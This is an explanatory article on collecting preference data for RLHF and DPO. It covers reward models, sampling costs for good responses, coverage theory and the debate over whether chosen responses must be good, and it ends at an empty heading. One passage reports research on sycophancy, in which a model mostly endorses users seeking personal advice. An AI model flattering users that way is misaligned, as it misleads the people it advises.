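# Obtaining high-quality preference data for RLHF: sampling and elicitation costs

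## What is preference data and how does RLHF use it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Most readers can pick the better of two answers or poems, even though nobody has a formula for what makes an answer helpful or a poem good. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model to produce responses like the ones readers preferred. The choices, together with the texts readers compared, are called preference data.

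Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Response A begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule. Response B begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule with its first word. A reader who checks both against the prompt marks A as better. This judgement is called a label. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair, in which A is the chosen response and B is the rejected response. A language model can also compare or score responses in a person's place, and is then called an AI judge.

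Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one they preferred. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains. They also wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The same applies to text, since judging a poem is easier than writing one.

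### From language model to policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run samples one response from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In RLHF, the model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y. Ten requests for the goldfish poem might produce three poems that obey the rule. The success rate, p, is the underlying probability that one sampled response meets a stated quality bar.

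The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked several of the model's own responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, the fine-tuned model (the policy) wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This stage used no human labels. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original GPT-3, which is over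 a hundred times larger.

Preference training is now one of several stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a small run of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on such problems can do without preference labels, but developers still rely on comparisons for tone, clarity and tact, which a program can't check in the same way.

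### How labels become scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, the reward r. To connect that number with labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

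The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the first goldfish poem 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that readers will prefer the first in about 82 of 100 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the odds of a win.

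Training starts from arbitrary scores and corrects them pair by pair. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20. If the two poems' scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push the scores towards the right order. Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert stresses, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

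The formula doesn't account for carelessness. As the difference in reward grows, the predicted chance of a wrong label approaches zero, but people still misclick at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 82% in the goldfish case to 79% and caps every prediction at 95%.

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

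average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses sampled from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If those responses are typically ten times as probable under π as under π₀, the divergence is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.23 points of reward.

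The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. A policy trained only to raise the score can drift into repetition, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point. Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

### Training without a reward model

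Reinforcement learning on top of a separate reward model is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. The objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted, with each response's old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards and expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

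r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and so share the same Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with no reward model in between:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

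Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that later comparisons found DPO slightly worse, though developers still use it widely because it is much simpler.

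The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen goldfish poem and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. If training instead halves the probability of the chosen poem and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the loss falls further, to 0.616. The probability lost by both poems in the second case goes to responses that nobody compared. Lambert notes that this happens in practice and that its exact effect is not well understood.

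### Building a dataset

All of this requires preference pairs. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides collecting them into four steps: generating prompts, generating responses, filtering the responses and labelling them. Each step has its own cost.

Prompts come from users or from people paid to write them. OpenAI had to ask contractors to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Hu and colleagues drew prompts from many categories and kept only the hard ones. They had their own SFT model and GPT-4 answer each prompt, scored both answers with an existing reward model, and kept the prompt only if GPT-4's score was higher by more than a set margin. This filtering requires two generated responses and two scores per prompt before any preference pairs are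 collected.

The simplest way to get responses is to sample the policy twice. For better responses, a team can draw N and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), or ask the model to criticise, revise or redo its attempt and keep the result as training data (follow-up prompting). It can also get responses from a human writer or a stronger model. Hu and colleagues want the chosen response, if not both, to come from a model at least as strong as the one being trained; for a 13-billion-parameter model, they suggest a 65-billion-parameter model or GPT-4. The expense at this step is computing time, access to the stronger model or a writer's wages. If a prompt contains a checkable rule, as in Lambert's example of a goldfish poem, the team can prompt a model once with the rule and once without it, then label the first response as preferred, provided it obeys the rule.

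Filtering removes pairs that would waste a labeller's time. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. They discarded pairs with equal scores, from which a reward model learns nothing, and pairs at opposite extremes, such as a 5 against a 1, reasoning that a reward model can already tell those apart. This keeps pairs with a moderate quality gap, which is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. The filter requires one GPT-4 call per response but reduces the number of pairs that people need to label.

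Many projects collect preferences on a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; a scale with an even number of points rules out ties. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators chose among seven options and wrote a justification. The researchers then averaged the three most similar judgements on each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. They excluded pairs that came out at zero, a tie, from training, although several people had already labelled them. Most reward-model training uses only which response won, even when the labels are graded. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta instead used a loss that required a larger gap between the two responses' scores where annotators had seen a larger difference in quality. A large order of human labels can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

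Few candidates survive all four steps. Hu and colleagues started with roughly 150,000 prompts and lost about 10% at the prompt stage. Filtering removed nearly 60% of the rest, leaving 54,000 pairs, and labelling removed nearly half of those, leaving 30,000. Each usable pair therefore required about five prompts with their responses and nearly two human reviews.

The smaller set produced the better reward model. Across four public benchmarks, average accuracy in predicting people's preferences rose from 67.5% to 68.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 70.4% to 71.4% for the 65-billion one. These are modest gains for reviewing 54,000 pairs by hand. Hu and colleagues recommend the full procedure only for later stages of reward-model training and for specialised domains, and public or AI-labelled data for earlier stages.

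### What "on-policy" and "chosen" mean

In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy only if the latest version of the policy produced it. People cannot label fast enough to keep up with every update, so work on preference data uses the term more loosely. Two goldfish poems are on-policy if the model being trained, or a slightly earlier version of it, wrote them. A GPT-4 poem used to train a small model is off-policy. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from SFT versions of the model, and some used outputs from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on its current best policy.

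Practitioners generally prefer on-policy pairs because each model has its own phrasing, and a reward model or DPO run works best on text that resembles the policy's own. Lambert treats this as an important assumption but concedes that the need for on-policy data is poorly documented. The preference is also in some tension with Hu and colleagues' demand that chosen responses come from stronger models. Teams that reuse a public dataset and lack the model that wrote it can partly compensate, as Rafailov and colleagues propose, by first running SFT on the chosen responses so that the reference policy resembles that model.

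A "chosen" response is better than the other response in its pair, but it can still be bad. Suppose the policy is poor at the goldfish task and writes two four-sentence poems, one that breaks the rule in one sentence and one that breaks it in all four. A careful reader marks the first as better, so it enters the dataset as the chosen response even though it fails the prompt. Lambert observes that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong, if the label is correct.

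Such a pair is handled like any other, because the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give an 82% preference for the first poem, and so do rewards of −3.5 and −5.0. DPO also uses only the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. A label therefore gives the order of two responses without showing how good either one is. A graded label such as "A much better" adds the size of the gap between the two poems, but not how far the better one falls short of what the user asked for.

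## Why are good responses hard to obtain?

A team that samples its policy twice and labels the pair can easily get a chosen response that fails the prompt, because that response only has to be better than the other one. Good responses are harder to get than labelled pairs, for four reasons. The policy may rarely write one. People can write one, but writing takes much longer than judging. The judge may not recognise a good response. And as training improves the policy, responses that once stood out become ordinary.

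### How many samples one good response takes

Suppose each sample meets the quality bar with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the average number of samples up to and including the first success. The team always draws at least one. With probability 1 − p that sample fails, and the team is back where it began. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

At p = 1% the average is 100 samples, but a budget of 100 would still come up empty 37% of the time. The chance that all n samples fail is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that number has to be 0.05 or less:

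n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Average samples, 1/p | Samples for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.3 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

When p is small, the last column is roughly 3/p. The goldfish poem, with three successes in ten, is in the top row and needs few samples. A dataset of 30,000 pairs, the size of Hu and colleagues' final dataset, would take about three million samples if each pair needed one good response at p = 1%.

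The success rate depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With one prompt format, a one-billion-parameter model answered only 0.08% of the problems correctly, although 62.6% of its responses were correctly formatted with answer tags. Another prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, which cuts the average number of samples per correct answer from 1,250 to between five and six.

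Low success rates also occur where no program can check the answer. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, answer 1,000 requests for personal advice. Only 11.5% of the responses took a clear side on what the user had done, and 82.6% of those endorsed it. Pushing back is often reasonable, since only about half of the human responses that took a side on such requests endorsed the user. But only about 20 of the model's 1,000 responses openly pushed back, so a team would need about 50 samples to get each example. The researchers therefore generated additional candidates by prompting the model to respond from the viewpoint of other people in the conflict, or to rewrite the request from someone else's point of view before answering.

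### Why an average success rate misleads

The formulas above apply to one prompt at a time. If half of a set of 100 prompts have p = 20% and half have p = 0.01%, the average is about 10%, for which the table gives 29 samples. Drawing 29 samples per prompt would solve nearly all of the easy half but almost none of the hard half. Each hard prompt would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one good response.

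Measured success rates cluster near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On each problem, the chance that all n attempts failed fell exponentially with n, matching the predicted (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The average failure rate across all the problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny success rates.

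If the success rate per sample, p, varies evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the share of prompts still unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Ten samples therefore leave 9% of prompts unsolved. If p were 50% for every prompt, the average would be the same, but ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a similarly slow decline for any set of prompts whose success rates follow a power law near zero.

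With few samples, a team can't tell a small success rate p from zero. At 95% confidence, eight failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 31%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, notes that a problem with no success in 8 samples may still be solvable within 256. If p is 1%, for instance, there is a 92% chance that all 8 samples fail and the same chance that 256 samples include at least one success.

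Teams often discard prompts that produced no successful response, which skews the dataset towards easy prompts. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a dataset built by sampling answers to the MATH training problems and keeping the correct ones. This filtering dropped more than half of the hardest problems. The hardest level was the largest in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the final responses. More attempts would probably have solved many of the dropped problems, since DeepSeekMath models found correct answers to over 99% of a MATH test set when they had enough attempts.

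Newer filters can have the same effect. To collect training data for web-research agents, *SlimSearcher* (2026) runs each query four times and keeps it only if some runs succeed and some fail. A query with a 50% chance of success per run passes this filter 87.5% of the time, one with a 10% chance about 34% of the time, and one with a 1% chance only 4% of the time. The filter also removes very easy queries, so those it keeps tend to be of medium difficulty.

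One remedy is to sample more responses to the prompts that don't yet have a correct one. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of 2 attempts per problem, then 10 more for those still unsolved, then 100 more. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of finding a correct answer rises from 2% after the first round to 68% after the last.

### Judging is cheaper than writing

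Judging a response is easier than writing one, which Lambert considers a core reason why preference data works so well. This also makes labels cheaper than good responses, so a team can fill a dataset with correct labels on mediocre text long before it has many responses worth imitating.

Sampling a good response is faster than writing one only when p, the probability that a sampled response is good, is high enough, because someone has to read the failures. Finding a good response takes 1/p readings on average. If reading a response takes a minute and writing a good one takes an hour, sampling takes ten minutes at p = 10% and an hour and forty minutes at p = 1%, and writing is faster when p is below about 1.7%.

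### When the judge misses the good response

All of this assumes that the judge can recognize a good response. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) models selection in two steps. At least one of K samples has to be correct, and then an imperfect scoring model has to rank a correct one highest. Drawing more samples helps with the first step, but it also produces more wrong answers that the scoring model might mistakenly score highly.

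When good responses are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can accept more bad responses than good ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If 10% of responses are good, then out of 1,000 samples the judge accepts 90 good responses and 45 bad ones, so two-thirds of the accepted responses are good. If only 1% are good, the judge accepts about 9 good responses and 50 bad ones, and the good share of accepted responses falls to 15%. If 0.1% are good, that share is under 2%.

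These error rates are invented for illustration. Real error rates are hard to measure on expert tasks because doing so requires a second, reliable judge. A labeller with no legal training may well prefer the more fluent of two contract clauses without noticing that only the other is enforceable.

Judges' errors are also systematic. Lambert lists a tendency to judge a response by its opening, and biases towards length and certain kinds of formatting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which users seeking personal advice rated flattering models as better and trusted them more. If users did the labelling, the 20 responses in 1,000 that pushed back might lose their comparisons.

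### A standard that rises with the policy

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve. About 2.3% of samples, or one in 44, will be at least two standard deviations above the average. If training raises the average by one standard deviation, 16% of samples will reach that original level, and after a second gain of the same size, half will. But finding a response two standard deviations above the new average will still take about 44 samples.

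A fixed standard, such as obeying the goldfish rule, gets easier to meet as the policy improves, and only the standard of "clearly better than what the policy usually writes" rises with the policy.

Training may also reduce the spread in response quality. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with checkable answers tends to make a model's responses cover a narrower range than the original model's did. In the example above, if the spread halved along with the first gain in average quality, only one response in 44 would still reach the old mark.

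Human labelling is slow. A typical contract with a data vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, according to Lambert, and data that a team can't use for training right away often loses value. Meta collected Llama 2's preference data in 14 stages. How quickly preference data loses value is still uncertain.

### What training can learn when good responses are missing

Theorists call the probability that a policy or dataset gives to good responses its coverage. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) works out what DPO learns about responses missing from its data.

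DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset. If one policy minimises that loss, so does any other that keeps the same relative probabilities among those responses, whatever it does with the remaining probability. An excellent response that appears in no pair could become more likely or less likely without affecting the loss. Kim and colleagues also calculated how one training step changes the policy's probability of a response y:

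change in β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ≈ 2α × s × q × (W − Ŵ)

Here α is the step size, s measures how sensitive y's probability is to the model's parameters, and q is how often y appears in the data. W is the actual rate at which y beats its rivals, and Ŵ is the rate implied by the policy's current probabilities. If y never appears, q is zero and so is the update. The last factor, W − Ŵ, is also relevant to the rising standard. When a response wins 90% of its comparisons and the policy implies 50%, the gap is 40 points. Once the policy implies 85%, the gap is 5 points and the update is an eighth as large, other things being equal.

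The theorem assumes labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known true reward. It also assumes that training can change each response's probability separately, but in a language model all responses share the same parameters. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, one training step on a single pair barely changed the probability of unrelated responses but made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one noticeably more likely. Training can therefore make good responses more likely even when the data omits them, if they resemble ones it contains. The theorem doesn't predict how far this effect extends.

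The results on speed come from a much simpler model, in which a response is a single number and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. In this model, replacing one response in each pair with the best of K samples strengthens the training signal most when the policy is far from the target. But the model assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, so it doesn't cover the case where good responses are missing.

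The gains were modest with a real eight-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in an existing dataset with the model's own highest-scoring samples, and the resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. This rose to 58.6% after a second round.

Other theory links coverage to the number of samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model π̂ with a policy π that does the task well:

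Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for y sampled from π

If the good policy writes some answer 20% of the time and the model writes it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 2,000, and best-of-100 sampling will rarely find it. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, given a reliable score. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. On a graph-reasoning task, they also found that coverage could get worse during training while the model's average fit to the data improved.

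Poor coverage can increase the number of samples a method needs far more than the number of labels. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define C as the largest ratio between the ideal policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Any method in their framework must draw at least on the order of min{C, exp(R/β)} samples, where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the second term is about 22,000. A method can need far fewer labels than this if it seeks out informative responses. If it labels whatever the policy writes, as online DPO does, it can need as many labels as samples. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, roughly a language model in which only the last layer can change.

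*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) cites a more encouraging theoretical result, that training on a fixed dataset can match any policy whose responses the dataset covers well. The data can come from a weaker source, as long as good responses appear in it often enough.

### Coverage in reinforcement learning experiments

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a common method samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *POPE* (2026) explains that if every answer fails, all the scores equal the average and the update is zero, so the model improves on easy problems and stalls on hard ones. At the 0.08% success rate on GSM8K, all the answers in a group of eight are wrong 99.4% of the time.

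Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting success rate directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded four models for producing a particular film quote and gave no reward for near misses. They then repeated the experiment after fine-tuning each model on the quote.

| Model | Success rate before and after RL | The same, with fine-tuning first |
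| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The results in the middle column could be due to differences between the models, but the last column makes that unlikely, since the same models learned the quote once they sometimes produced it. Reciting a quote is a toy task, but *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) found something similar on reasoning problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row. Training on these problems directly helped little or not at all. Rewriting them in easier formats produced some correct answers, and training on those also raised accuracy on the original versions.

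A success rate near zero can rise during training. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes prompts that go unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solved. A prompt whose samples all fail contributes no update, so the change has to start with either a lucky correct sample or training on other prompts. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives harder prompts more weight. In a maze task and on GSM8K, more prompts kept producing at least one correct answer with this method than with two standard methods.

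Partial credit can also help training overcome a low success rate. Clay and colleagues trained a model on one competition problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this rate to 10.2%. Rewarding intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%, although the researchers had to know the solution to decide which steps deserved credit. When they had first trained the model to avoid the right answer, it never recovered that answer, even with partial credit. Preference labels can work similarly, because a labeller can choose the better of two goldfish poems that both break the rule, before the policy has written one that obeys it.

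## Must the preferred response be good, or only better than the other?

When two goldfish poems both break the rules, a labeller who picks the better one shows the policy which way to improve but gives it no example of success. Two papers from the summer of 2025 seem to disagree about whether that is enough. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues) reports improving models with pairs in which weaker models had written both responses. If weak pairs are enough, a team can avoid much of the expense of finding good responses.

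Both groups trained with DPO and ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training. So a difference in starting models can't explain the disagreement.

### Evidence that chosen responses should be good

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model sorted the five into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. The researchers built sets of pairs from different tiers, trained a model on each set with DPO and tested it on several benchmarks. The largest differences appeared on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, adjusted for response length. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

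| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Raising the rejected response from worst to high cost only 2.9.

In the first four rows, the rejected response stays the same, so a better chosen response also widens the quality gap, which grew from an average of 3.6 to 7.6 on the reward model's scale. Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. At roughly equal gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 points where the gap was wide and 7.1 where it was narrow. When the chosen responses stayed the same and the rejected ones changed, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and only 0.8 in another where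 the gap more than tripled.

Developers often try to widen the quality gap between the two responses, for example by drawing more samples and pairing the best with the worst. Pan and colleagues argue that this works mainly because more samples produce a better chosen response. They cite an earlier experiment in which pairing the best sample with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

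Even low-over-worst pairs, the weakest in the table, doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score and produced more than half of the total gain. But poor chosen responses can also make a model worse. On a smaller set of prompts from another public dataset, Open Assistant 2, low-over-worst pairs lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 74.3 to 66.5, while best-over-worst pairs lowered it only to 72.3.

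### Evidence that a gap is enough

Geng and colleagues also began with UltraFeedback, but removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. The strongest remaining model was Vicuna-33B. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, comparing imitation of the chosen responses (SFT) with DPO on the pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT cut the average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. For the 3B model, SFT cut the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it to 59.0.

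These DPO gains are small, but training the models to imitate the same chosen responses clearly harmed them. To explain this, Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can improve beyond the quality of the chosen responses as long as those responses are better than the rejected ones in some informative way.

A more controlled experiment used a trait that a program can count, the number of bold sections in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when a prompt asked for them, and Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three.

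| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections moved it towards writing three, but training it to prefer three sections over two made it write more. The last two rows show that DPO alone doesn't cause the increase, since reversing the preference reversed the effect and pairs with equal numbers of sections left the model almost unchanged. Nothing in the pairs set an upper limit, and the model ended up putting nearly every word in bold, which would have made it useless to a team that wanted seven sections.

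To test general quality, the researchers took 50,000 prompts and paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses with those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. No chosen response was better than what the larger model could already write. Training the larger model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate those responses lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's responses lowered it to 63.2.

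### A recipe without strong models

The original Tülu 3 recipe has many models, some with over 70 billion parameters, answer about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of using a judge. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling and cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original.

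The cheap pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. The 0.4 difference is too small to favour the cheap recipe, especially as both teams picked their best run from several random seeds. But the cheap pairs matched the original data even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 on average against 4.44. The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with it and 54.8 with the model's own preference data.

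Labelling by model size is crude, but it agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from training on the free size-based labels.

Not every gain in this experiment supports the hypothesis. On average, Qwen 2.5 3B matched the model being trained, but it scored far higher on MATH, a competition maths benchmark (63.1 against 31.2). The trained model's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore come from chosen responses that were better than its own. The pairs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B responses as chosen and 0.5B responses as rejected give cleaner evidence. The 1.5B model scored 66.2 on GSM8K, well below the trained model's initial 76.0, yet training on these pairs raised the trained model's score to 79.8.

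Geng and colleagues then paired all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which made 21 datasets. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, the gains were smaller than the gap would predict. Once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better responses added little.

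Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Training on these datasets lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because the model then unlearns good behaviour.

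### What the DPO formula allows

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions:

π(y | x) ∝ [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β) × π₀(y | x)

Here π_chosen and π_rejected are the probabilities of response y among the chosen and the rejected responses, and π₀ is the reference policy. The result holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It allows a model to become much better than its chosen responses, although Pan and colleagues take it as support for the view that a model can't.

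Suppose that goldfish poems differ only in whether they obey the rule. The reference policy obeys it half the time, as do 60% of the chosen poems and 40% of the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10:

weight for obeying = (0.6 / 0.4)^10 × 0.5 ≈ 28.8

weight for breaking = (0.4 / 0.6)^10 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0087

The trained policy obeys the rule with probability 28.8 / (28.8 + 0.0087), or about 99.97%, far more often than the chosen poems do. Other values give very different results:

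| Chosen poems that obey | Rejected poems that obey | β | Trained policy obeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0.1 | 99.97% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |

In the second row, the chosen poems are worse than the reference policy's own. Imitating them would pull the policy down towards 30%, but DPO raises it to 99.5%. Reversing the pairs has the opposite effect, as it did in the bold-section experiment.

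The last row is the special case that Pan and colleagues use to argue for a ceiling. With β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference policy, the trained policy exactly matches the distribution of chosen responses. But they report that β is usually between 0.03 and 0.1, and they used 0.1. Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response, with β set to 5 or 10. For a response of 700 tokens (word fragments), this corresponds to a β of roughly 0.007 to 0.014 applied to the whole response, which by the formula would push the policy even further beyond its data.

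The formula describes training that continues until the loss can fall no further. Real runs stop after one or two passes through the data, so they should not be expected to reach 99.97%. The formula still suggests why wider gaps stop helping, since making the rejected poems worse can barely improve a policy already at 99.97%. A similar limit appears during training. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) explains that DPO weights each pair by σ(−u), where u is the implicit reward the policy currently assigns to the preferred response minus the reward it assigns to the rejected one. The weight is 50% at u = 0 and 0.7% at u = 5.

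The quality of the chosen responses still matters in this formula, because DPO can amplify only differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If chosen and rejected poems rhyme equally often, training on them won't improve the rhymes. If no poem in either set rhymes, the ratio for rhyming poems is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no prediction.

### Responses that appear in no pair

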